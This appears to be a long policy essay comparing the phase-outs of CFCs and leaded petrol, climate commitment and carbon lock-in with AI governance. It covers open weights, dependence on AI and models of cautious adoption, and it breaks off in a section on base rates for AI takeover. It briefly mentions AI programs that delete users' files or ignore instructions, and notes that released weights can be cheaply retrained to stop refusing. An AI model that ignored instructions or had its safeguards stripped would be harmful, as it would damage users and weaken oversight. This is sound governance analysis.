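The first control on CFCs came quickly because it cost little. In the mid-1970s Americans used nearly half the world's CFCs, mostly in spray cans, which could use other propellants or a pump instead. News of the threat to the ozone layer led shoppers to cut aerosol purchases by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1978 the EPA banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent.

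### The road to the Montreal Protocol

CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Europe did not follow the American ban. The British government was close to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large CFC maker whose exports earned foreign currency. American interest also faded after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs.

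The news of the ozone hole two months later made the danger vivid. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, dropped its opposition and supported an international freeze on emissions. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear but suggests several: CFCs were not especially profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it was making progress on substitutes that it could sell abroad if other countries also gave up CFCs. In 1988, after a scientific panel organised by NASA confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the hole, DuPont promised to stop making them altogether.

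Reagan's officials disagreed over whether to seek deep cuts. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost. The EPA reached a similar conclusion. The table gives its figures and a later estimate for the whole world, all from Sunstein's article:

| Policy | Benefits counted | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar |
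|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US makes the cuts alone | American | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | American | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| All parties carry out the Montreal Protocol | Worldwide, to 2060 | $1,131 billion | $235 billion | $5 |

The estimates are not comparable, since Americans cannot gain three times as much as the whole world. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and used a low discount rate, so it gave deaths in the distant future almost as much weight as deaths in the near future. The worldwide estimate stops in 2060, but even so it shows benefits of about five times the costs.

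In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between the 95 per cent cut the United States wanted and the freeze Europe preferred. Poorer countries, which had caused little of the damage, could increase their use, up to a limit, for ten years before making cuts. The treaty also barred its members from trading CFCs with countries that did not join.

Three years later in London, governments agreed to end CFC production altogether by 2000. ICI now saw a market for substitutes, and Europe supported the ban. Later amendments brought the deadline forward to 1996 for rich countries, while poorer ones had until 2010. The London meeting also set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

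### How lead left petrol

Lead began to disappear from American petrol partly because it ruined catalytic converters. Carmakers fitted these to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required them to cut carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases. In a converter, hot exhaust flows over a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal, which helps the gases react to form less harmful ones. Lead coats the metal and stops the reactions. Cars with converters therefore needed unleaded petrol, starting with the 1975 models, and the EPA made filling stations stock it.

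Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute much of the fall in lead to drivers replacing their old cars. Freeman's cost-benefit review, *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*, lists the removal of lead among the clear successes of American environmental policy, but lists the controls on vehicle pollution that led to catalytic converters among the failures. The removal of lead thus began largely as a side effect of a policy that Freeman thinks cost more than it was worth.

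The EPA also limited lead to protect health. Its 1973 rules limited the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, so a refiner could comply by selling more unleaded fuel. By the early 1980s lead levels had fallen by about 80 per cent. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review that was widely expected to loosen the rules, but the EPA tightened them in 1982. In *Leading the Charge*, Loeb explains that the public opposed any loosening, and that refiners who had already paid for new equipment did not want their competitors excused from doing the same.

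Small refiners could not easily afford the equipment, so the EPA let refineries trade lead credits. The limit was 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. A refinery that made 10 million gallons with 0.9 grams in each would use 2 million grams less than it was allowed, and could sell that allowance to a refinery making the same amount with 1.3 grams in each gallon. Together they would use as much lead as if both had used 1.1 grams per gallon. Newell and Rogers estimate that the system saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though it probably led to more violations. Loeb thinks the savings mattered less than the agreement they made possible between large and small refiners.

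By 1985 about 16 per cent of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, which was cheaper at the pump. The EPA decided to cut lead in leaded petrol by more than 90 per cent, to 0.1 grams per gallon. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues at the agency estimated the effects for 1986:

| Effect of the new limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
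|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Less of other air pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Extra refining costs** | **608** |

The evidence on blood pressure was so new that the EPA did not rely on it, but the other benefits still exceeded the costs by $1.3 billion. Maintenance and fuel savings alone came to $1.1 billion, because leaded petrol corroded exhausts and fouled spark plugs. The rule's benefits would have covered its costs even if lead had been harmless to people. The estimate of benefits to children was low because it covered only those with more than 25 µg/dL of lead in their blood and left out any permanent loss of intelligence.

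Joel Schwartz (1994), the lead author, later argued that the analysis settled the question of cost and left only the timing in dispute. Leaded paint contains the same poison as leaded petrol but is much harder to deal with. Schwartz reports that removing it from American homes would cost billions of dollars and that the housing department had made little progress.

The United States banned lead in road fuel from 1996, but many poorer countries went on using it. In 2002 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started a partnership with governments, oil companies and carmakers to help these countries stop. Sub-Saharan Africa had largely stopped by 2006. Innospec, the last large maker of the additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. Algeria's filling stations sold the last leaded petrol for cars in July 2021. UNEP estimates that ending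 the use of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year, though this figure is as uncertain as the other death tolls for lead.

Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel. In 2023 the EPA concluded that their emissions endanger public health, and American regulators and industry aim to phase out leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030. Regulators approved an unleaded replacement in 2022, but airports have been slow to adopt it.

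### Why the ozone treaty worked and the Kyoto Protocol did not

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 asked industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels over the period 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it. According to Sunstein, this was because American leaders compared the costs and benefits to their own country. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even by acting alone, but influential studies suggested that it would lose from Kyoto even if every other country complied.

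However, US cuts in CFCs alone would only have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA estimated that the ozone layer would shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States made cuts, and by 1.2 per cent with the treaty. National self-interest explains why the United States led, but protecting the ozone layer depended on other countries joining.

Barrett explains this better. He argues that a treaty succeeds only if countries join, comply and make deep cuts. The threat of a trade ban gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol, since it would have stopped outsiders from buying CFCs from members or selling to them. Members never had to carry out the threat, which was credible because they did not want CFC factories to move abroad. The fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, and the cuts were permanent.

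Under Kyoto, by contrast, countries had to impose the main penalty on themselves. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it also had to agree to its next limit, so it could insist on a generous one or leave the treaty. Barrett pointed to Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target. Canada withdrew in 2011. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021), Barrett says the 2015 Paris climate agreement also fails to assure countries that others will do their part.

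Barrett also acknowledges that conditions for solving the ozone problem were unusually favourable. The damage was large, the substitutes were cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements. Magraw (2008) stresses in a reply to Sunstein that far more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss. A trade ban modelled on Montreal would be hard to apply to carbon dioxide, because officials would have to work out how much was emitted in making each imported product. A good treaty therefore probably helped more with CFCs than it could have with fossil fuels.

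Sunstein thought it was not at all clear that the world as a whole stood to gain from Kyoto, but Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, estimated that the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts in the cheapest way. If Barrett is right, Kyoto's failure is more worrying, because governments failed to agree on something that would have left the world better off.

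### Cheating and harmful substitutes

CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, tested how well the treaty is enforced. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the level of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Official reports showed almost no production, so someone was probably making it illegally.

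The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal ones. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level, soon enough to prevent a long delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

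The violation lasted for years, and scientists discovered it from air measurements rather than from the production figures that governments report under the treaty. They could not locate the rest of the increase because large parts of the world had no suitable monitoring stations. Enforcement worked in the end, but it depended on other countries being able to measure CFC-11 in the air.

The legal substitutes also did harm. Industry first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone, though less of it. The Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action* reports that HCFC levels fell by 0.75 per cent in their first recorded decline. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next replacement, contain no chlorine and leave the ozone layer almost unharmed, but many trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

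Kyoto's system of carbon credits made one HFC problem worse. Factories that make a common HCFC refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. They could earn credits by destroying it. Barrett cites an estimate that the credits were worth almost twice as much as the refrigerant, which gave factories a reason to make more refrigerant so they could destroy more HFC-23.

In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFC use by more than 80 per cent over the following decades. Some of the newest refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a long-lasting PFAS. Methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which refiners used to replace some of the lead in petrol, also caused problems. It leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and many American states later banned it.

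These mistakes were much smaller than the original harm. Phasing out CFCs also slowed global warming. Barrett cites a 2007 study which found that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to.

### Whether the record is reassuring

An optimist can point out that people found both harms and stopped them before society collapsed. Governments acted on CFCs while scientists were still establishing what had caused the ozone hole. Substitutes then cost less than expected, partly because the rules gave companies a reason to develop them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, agrees that humanity has dealt surprisingly well with the problems technology creates. He is much less confident about AI, because it could make new problems arrive faster than people can solve them.

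A pessimist can answer that leaded petrol stayed on sale for 98 years, despite warnings from the start. Its opponents needed carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter, which they did for other reasons, and companies resisted even when the evidence was strong. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group, the industry tried to reverse the American phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985. Also, only a few companies made CFCs and lead additives, and both had workable substitutes, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy and are still used more than sixty years after the 1965 warning to President Johnson.

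The case for pessimism about how reliably societies correct themselves is stronger. The phase-outs of CFCs and leaded petrol show that governments can end a profitable and widespread use of a product, but two unusually easy cases are little evidence of what happens in harder ones. The difference between leaded petrol and lead paint suggests that the cost of a remedy can matter more than the severity of the harm.

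### Garfinkel's distinction

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has suggested why some harms are corrected more reliably than others. If a technology mainly endangers its users, they will give it up once the danger outweighs the benefit. Passengers would stop flying if planes crashed too often, so airlines and manufacturers have a strong reason to make planes safe. An unsafe technology usually makes the world much worse only if most of the harm falls on people who do not use it.

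Garfinkel expects harm from malfunctions to shrink over time, because a machine that often fails is less useful to its owner and engineers generally want it to work. This argument does not cover failures so severe that nobody gets the chance to fix them. He worries more about harm to outsiders from a technology that works as intended, because neither the maker nor the user gains much by preventing it.

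CFCs solved the problem of poisonous refrigerant leaks, but they damaged the ozone layer even when every refrigerator worked perfectly, and it took a treaty to stop them. Similarly, the makers of leaded petrol soon made their factories safer, but exhaust from normally working engines went on poisoning the public for decades. Lead became easier to remove from petrol once it also damaged the catalytic converters in customers' own cars.

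Carbon dioxide is the clearest case of normal use harming outsiders, because even a perfectly efficient coal-fired power station must release it. Asbestos fits less well, because it stayed in use for decades even though it harmed the workers who handled it. Users and workers can press for a remedy only if they know about the harm and have some power to act.

Competition can also make people tolerate malfunctions. During the Cold War the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One crashed in Greenland in 1968, without a nuclear explosion. American leaders accepted such accidents for years because they thought the military advantage was worth it, and people in other countries shared the danger without having a say.

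### Conditions for correction, and how AI compares

The cases suggest six conditions that make correction more likely. The ratings in the table are judgements, and those for AI are the least certain.

| Condition | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Fossil fuels | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the harm and trace its cause | Yes, after 1985 | Partly, through blood tests | Partly | Partly |
| A substitute does the job at little extra cost | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | No |
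| A few producers dominate and can profit from the change | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| A country gains by acting alone | Yes, some | Yes | Seldom | Unclear |
| Outsiders can detect cheating | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Harm builds slowly enough for people to respond | Yes | Yes, but late | Partly | Unknown |

AI best meets the condition that harm be visible when a system malfunctions. Users notice when an AI program deletes their files or ignores instructions, and its developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 after safety failures. A gradual loss of trust in news or institutions is much harder to trace to a particular AI product.

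A more serious difficulty is that no known substitute offers all the benefits of a highly capable AI system without the risks. A refrigerator cools just as well without CFCs, but the ability that makes an AI system useful to a programmer can also make it useful to a criminal hacker. Developers can add safeguards and limit access, which may remove much of the danger at moderate cost.

Only a few companies can afford to train the most powerful AI systems, and they depend on a small number of chip manufacturers. This makes them easier to regulate than the millions of businesses that burn fossil fuels. But DuPont could expect to sell a replacement for CFCs, while an AI company that holds back a powerful system may lose customers to a rival. Companies that publish their models also give up control over who runs them, so later restrictions may have little effect.

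A country that makes its own AI systems safer protects its citizens from some accidents. But if it slows development, it may fear falling behind economically or militarily, and it would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere. Governments can look for large data centres by their buildings and electricity use, but a copied model, unlike CFC-11, leaves no trace in the air.

Applied to AI, Garfinkel's argument gives some reason to expect companies to fix everyday failures. It gives less reason to expect them to fix systems that faithfully help one person harm another. Garfinkel can most easily imagine unsafe AI doing permanent damage if it resembled a weapon of mass destruction, because governments might accept a high risk of accidents to gain an advantage over their enemies, and other people would bear much of that risk.

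## What cannot be undone: committed warming, carbon lock-in and their use as models for AI

Factories had stopped making almost all CFCs by 2010, yet the Antarctic ozone layer will not recover until the 2060s or later. How long a harm lasts depends partly on how quickly the pollutant disappears and how hard it is for people to give up the technology that produces it. People have suggested both kinds of delay as models for AI.

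### Stocks and lifetimes

Some pollutants build up because people release them faster than nature removes them. The amount already in the environment is the stock, and each year it changes as follows:

- change in stock = emissions − stock ÷ lifetime

The atmospheric lifetime of a gas is the average time a molecule stays in the air before it is destroyed. CFC-12, once the usual coolant in household refrigerators, has a lifetime of about 100 years, so roughly 1 per cent of the CFC-12 in the air disappears each year.

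Suppose the air holds 400 units of such a gas and factories release 10 more every year. Nature removes 4, so the stock grows by 6. If factories halve their emissions to 5 units, the stock still grows by 1 unit a year. It starts to shrink only when emissions fall below 4.

If emissions stop completely, the stock shrinks by about 1 per cent of whatever is left each year:

- stock after *t* years = starting stock × e^(−*t*/100)

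After 50 years, 61 per cent of the gas remains, and after 100 years, 37 per cent. It takes about 230 years for 90 per cent to disappear, and nobody has a practical way to speed this up.

Blood loses half its lead in about a month, while bone takes one to three decades.

Carbon dioxide has no single lifetime in the air, because hardly anything there destroys it and it moves into plants, soils and the sea at very different speeds. Plants and the surface of the ocean absorb some within years. Mixing into the deep ocean takes centuries, and seawater absorbs less as it becomes more acidic. *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (Solomon, Plattner and colleagues, 2009) puts the share of emitted carbon dioxide still in the air after a thousand years at about 20 per cent. Only reactions with rocks and sediments remove the rest, over many thousands of years.

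Fortunat Joos and colleagues (2013) averaged the results of several carbon-cycle models. The share of a pulse of carbon dioxide left in the air after *t* years is approximately:

- 0.22 + 0.22e^(−*t*/394) + 0.28e^(−*t*/37) + 0.28e^(−*t*/4)

The first term, 0.22, does not decline on this timescale. The table compares the formula's values with those for a gas with a 100-year lifetime.

| Years after release | CFC-12 still in the air | Carbon dioxide still in the air |
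|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 68% |
| 50 | 61% | 49% |
| 100 | 37% | 41% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 24% |

Carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere faster than CFC-12 for the first few decades and far more slowly after that. Solomon and colleagues give a quick way to estimate the long-term level. About half of emissions stay in the air while carbon dioxide is building up, and about a fifth remain after a thousand years, so two-fifths of the peak excess remains by then. If emissions stopped today, at 428 parts per million, the level in a thousand years would be about 340, compared with 280 before the Industrial Revolution.

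### Three meanings of committed warming

Committed warming is future warming that past emissions or existing equipment will cause. The amount depends on what one assumes will stop, and public debate often confuses three versions:

| What happens from now on | Further warming | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrations of greenhouse gases stay constant | About 0.6°C during the twenty-first century, from 2000 levels | IPCC (2007) |
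| Carbon dioxide emissions fall to zero at once | −0.36 to 0.29°C after 50 years | MacDougall and colleagues |
| Existing equipment runs to the end of its life | About 0.3°C, with a range of 0.1 to 0.7°C | Converted from Tong and colleagues' emissions |

The concentration of carbon dioxide stays constant only if people keep emitting as much as oceans and plants remove. Most of the further warming at a constant concentration would come from these future emissions. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is there warming in the pipeline?* that many readers of the 2007 IPCC report thought past emissions had made this warming unavoidable.

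MacDougall and colleagues compared 18 climate models to find out what past emissions alone would do. In each model, carbon dioxide rose until people had emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about a third more than the real total so far, and then emissions stopped. Fifty years later, the simulated planet had cooled by an average of 0.07°C. The change was small because two effects nearly cancel. The ocean and plants keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but the ocean also absorbs less heat as it catches up with the warmer air, so more heat stays at the surface.

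Results varied widely around the average. In some models the planet cooled substantially, and in others it went on warming for decades or even millennia. The experiment also left out other pollutants. If people stopped burning fossil fuels, the particles that reflect sunlight would disappear within weeks and the planet would warm at first, then cool gradually as methane and other shorter-lived gases declined.

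Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, instead estimated future emissions if people kept using the equipment they already had. They listed the world's power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers at the end of 2018, and assumed that each would last as long as similar equipment had in the past, such as 40 years for a power station and 15 for a car. Together they would emit another 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, that would add about 0.3°C. Planned power stations would bring the total to 846 billion tonnes.

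This estimate is partly a forecast of human behaviour. Tong and colleagues give a range of 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes, depending on how long the equipment lasts and how heavily people use it. Owners can also retire it early. Power stations and industrial plants account for more than three-quarters of the committed emissions but less than a quarter of the equipment's value, about $5 trillion of $22 trillion. Closing them early would therefore cost much less per tonne avoided than scrapping cars.

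### Warming that stays, and the dispute over how much is coming

A commitment of roughly zero means that temperatures stop rising when emissions end but remain elevated. In the simulations by Solomon and colleagues, they stayed within about 0.5°C of their level at the end of emissions until the year 3000. Carbon dioxide falls slowly, which cools the air, but the ocean also takes up less heat, which largely offsets that cooling. Both processes depend on how fast the deep ocean mixes.

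Some of the damage lasts as long as the warming. Solomon and colleagues expected dry-season rainfall to fall by about 8 to 10 per cent in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia if carbon dioxide peaked at 450 parts per million. Rainfall fell by a similar amount in the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, but that drought lasted only 10 to 20 years. Sea level would keep rising for centuries as heat spread deeper into the ocean and the water expanded.

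This definition of "irreversible" excludes any attempt to remove carbon dioxide from the air or cool the planet artificially. It also does not cover warming that has not happened yet, as climate scientists pointed out in the title of RealClimate's *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unstoppable* (2009).

*Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen et al., 2023) estimates that holding greenhouse gases at today's concentrations would eventually warm the planet by 10°C, or by 8°C if particles kept reflecting as much sunlight as they do now. These figures include the effects of slow changes such as the melting of ice sheets. The paper says that this is not committed warming and that cutting emissions quickly would prevent most of it, so its estimate does not contradict MacDougall's near-zero result.

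Scientists still disagree about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide and whether warming is accelerating. Hansen and colleagues estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4.8°C of warming, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. They also thought that particles in the air had been masking more warming than most scientists believed, and predicted that cleaner air would raise the rate to at least 0.27°C a decade. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that the measurements showed steady warming rather than acceleration. Human-caused warming is now about 0.27°C a decade, which supports Hansen on acceleration. It is weaker evidence for his 4.8°C estimate, because cleaner air could speed up warming even if the climate were less sensitive than he thinks.

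### Carbon lock-in

Tong's figure of 658 billion tonnes covers only equipment, but institutions and habits built around fossil fuels also keep people burning them. Gregory Unruh introduced the term carbon lock-in in 2000 for the way all three keep fossil fuels in use after alternatives exist.

Unruh based the idea of carbon lock-in on increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Petrol cars, for example, became cheaper through mass production and better as engineers gained experience. As more people drove, filling stations became profitable and spread, which made cars more useful. Governments then built roads, universities trained engineers, and carmakers and oil companies gained the money and influence to defend the system. A rival technology had to compete with all of this, even if it was as good as the petrol car had been at the same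 stage of development.

Karen Seto and colleagues, including Unruh, divided lock-in into three kinds in 2016:

- **Infrastructure and technology:** a coal-fired power station is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run, so its owner has a reason to keep it going.
- **Institutions:** companies and officials who benefit from existing rules work to preserve them.
- **Behaviour:** people who live far from shops and work get used to driving, and may see no practical alternative.

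The three kinds of carbon lock-in reinforce one another. For example, people in a suburb without buses drive, and then vote for roads. Seto and colleagues add that the same forces can favour clean energy once enough people have invested in it.

Policy can reduce lock-in, but not the time carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. American drivers took about two decades to give up leaded petrol, but chemistry did not determine that pace.

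### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century, for instance, thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised on unpaved roads. By the time the effects are clear, the economy has adapted to the technology and changing it is slow and expensive.

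Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep alternatives available and to prefer options they could easily reverse if a choice turned out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

The earlier cases fit his account only in part. Carbon dioxide fits it well, because most of the world's economy ran on fossil fuels by the time scientists had detected human-caused warming. CFCs, however, were still fairly cheap to replace after decades of use, so late control is not always expensive. Early warning does not always lead to control either, since governments could have stopped leaded petrol at little cost in 1925 but did not.

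### Released AI models as a persistent stock

An AI model's weights are the numbers that its training produces, and they determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can change the model or switch it off. Once the company publishes them, anyone can download a copy, and the company cannot recall those copies. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

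Releasing a model's weights corresponds to emissions in the stock equation, and the copies last practically forever because files do not decay. If developers later discover that a published model can help with a serious crime, they can stop distributing it, but existing copies will still work. Safety training does not solve this, because people with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, often at low cost.

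The comparison between releasing a model and emitting a gas has limits. Twice as much CFC-12 destroys roughly twice as much ozone, but a thousandth copy of a model adds little to the danger if any criminal can already find one. Because the first release matters most, limiting later releases of the same model achieves much less than reducing emissions of a gas. A copy also does nothing until someone runs it, which takes computer chips and electricity.

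People can also make an old model less dangerous without deleting it. If a model can find a particular flaw in widely used software, that ability is nearly worthless once users have installed a fix. Other abilities, such as advising on how to make a poison that has no antidote, may stay dangerous for much longer. How long an ability stays dangerous depends on how long it takes to build defences, which varies with effort and the kind of harm, whereas CFC-12 has the same atmospheric lifetime whatever people do.

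### Dependence on AI as lock-in

Dependence on AI resembles carbon lock-in more than it resembles greenhouse gas accumulated in the atmosphere. A firm that uses AI for its accounts may redesign its work around the software and stop hiring people who can do the job without it. Its suppliers and customers may then expect the speed AI makes possible. If the system later proves harmful, the firm can switch it off quickly but may need years to rebuild the staff and working methods it had before.

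Skills may be the hardest part to replace. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from about 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it to about 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the decline. It covered a few months and doctors who had already worked without AI, so they could presumably regain the skill with practice. That would be harder for a profession whose younger members had never worked without AI.

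States can become dependent too. A government that relies on AI for its tax system or its armed forces may be unwilling to give it up while rivals keep using it. Companies that sell AI systems also have money to spend on lobbying, as oil companies did. Some writers fear that dependence could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions without deciding to.

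### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption

If a technology might turn out to be harmful and impossible to give up, there is a case for adopting it slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how slowly. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. They make four main assumptions:

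- There may be a "disaster", meaning the discovery that the new technology has very harmful uses. If there is one, it comes at an unpredictable time.
- After a disaster, some sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove chatbots from them even if they harm learning.
- The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.
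- Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

A sector should switch only when the extra output from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being trapped with it:

- extra output this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss if trapped

Here *μ* is the currently estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly chance of one if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. The loss is the output the old technology would have produced, plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output, added up over all future years with later years counting for less.

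For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set *μ* at 20 per cent to begin with, *λ* at 5 per cent and *η* at 50 per cent. In the first year, the chance of a disaster that traps a given sector is therefore 0.5 per cent. They assume that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output from the new technology. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Putting these numbers into their formula gives the following path, as long as no disaster occurs:

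| Year | Estimated chance of a disaster | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster-growing one. The faster-growing technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, delaying it by a few years loses relatively little.

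This result holds only if the damages are large. In sectors where the new technology would still produce more than it destroyed, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner, though the best path is still gradual. The exact dates mean little because Acemoglu and Lensman chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the real ones.

Without regulation, firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation could greatly harm a democracy and still be profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt the technology. A uniform tax across sectors cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing riskier sectors more, or barring them from using the new technology until it has proved safer elsewhere.

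### Whether waiting teaches anything

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that some of AI's harms come to light only when people use it, so delaying adoption can leave people knowing no more about its dangers than before.

His model has two periods. Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 4. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 1.4, a loss of 0.4. But using AI reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then give it up, they continue only in the 65 per cent of cases where it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.65 in the second period. Without discounting, the total is a gain of 0.25, so adopting AI at once to find out is worthwhile.

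If they cannot give it up, the same choice is a bad one, because there is then a 35 per cent chance of a second-period loss of 3, which turns the total into a loss of 0.8. When harm is less likely, it may be best to start with partial use. These results depend heavily on whether adoption is reversible, and Gans expects AI to have side effects that are hard to reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, which is close to Collingridge's advice.

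Both models treat a period without visible harm as evidence that the risk is lower. That is reasonable if harm appears soon after its cause, but asbestos cancers and the ozone hole took decades to appear. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, twenty years without visible harm reduce the estimated chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 8. If the harm could not have appeared within twenty years, the estimate should still be 20 per cent.

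Small experiments have the same weakness, because a short trial of leaded petrol would have shown that the cars ran well. Looking directly for the mechanism of harm, as Molina and Rowland did for CFCs, helps more. For a gradual effect of AI on skills, that would mean testing people before they start using the software, and then at regular intervals without it.

### Where the analogy fails

A company that rents an AI model over the internet can often switch to another within days or weeks, whereas a new coal-fired power station may run for 40 years. Even the chips in data centres become outdated within several years. An estimate like Tong's, based on how long existing equipment will last, would therefore give a fairly short commitment for AI.

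Replacing one AI model with another is less reassuring than it sounds, because it does not reduce dependence on AI. Some software also lasts longer than its makers intended. Banks and government offices still run programs written decades ago because many other systems rely on them, which makes replacement risky.

A more basic difference is that no physical law determines how long AI's effects will last. Climate scientists can use measured properties of air and seawater to calculate how much warming would follow an end to emissions, and the 18 models differ by less than a degree. Nobody can do the same for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of all sectors could not switch back, but the true share could be close to none or close to all. It also depends on choices that people have yet to make, such as whether hospitals keep training doctors to work without AI and whether companies publish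 the weights of their most capable models.

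## Counting near misses in a base rate

No general-purpose technology has caused human extinction, but the simplest base rate, zero, is a poor estimate of the risk from the next one. If each of 24 technologies had carried a 2 per cent risk of extinction, people would still have had a better than even chance of surviving them all. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate a probability from a record with no extinctions, and to allow for cases that might have ended much worse.

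### An estimate from a record with no extinctions

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tries several reference classes for the risk from AI that outperforms people at most tasks. One is earlier inventions. He went through a timeline of historic inventions, picked out those he could imagine causing an extinction-level catastrophe, and grouped them into categories. His figures imply ten categories.

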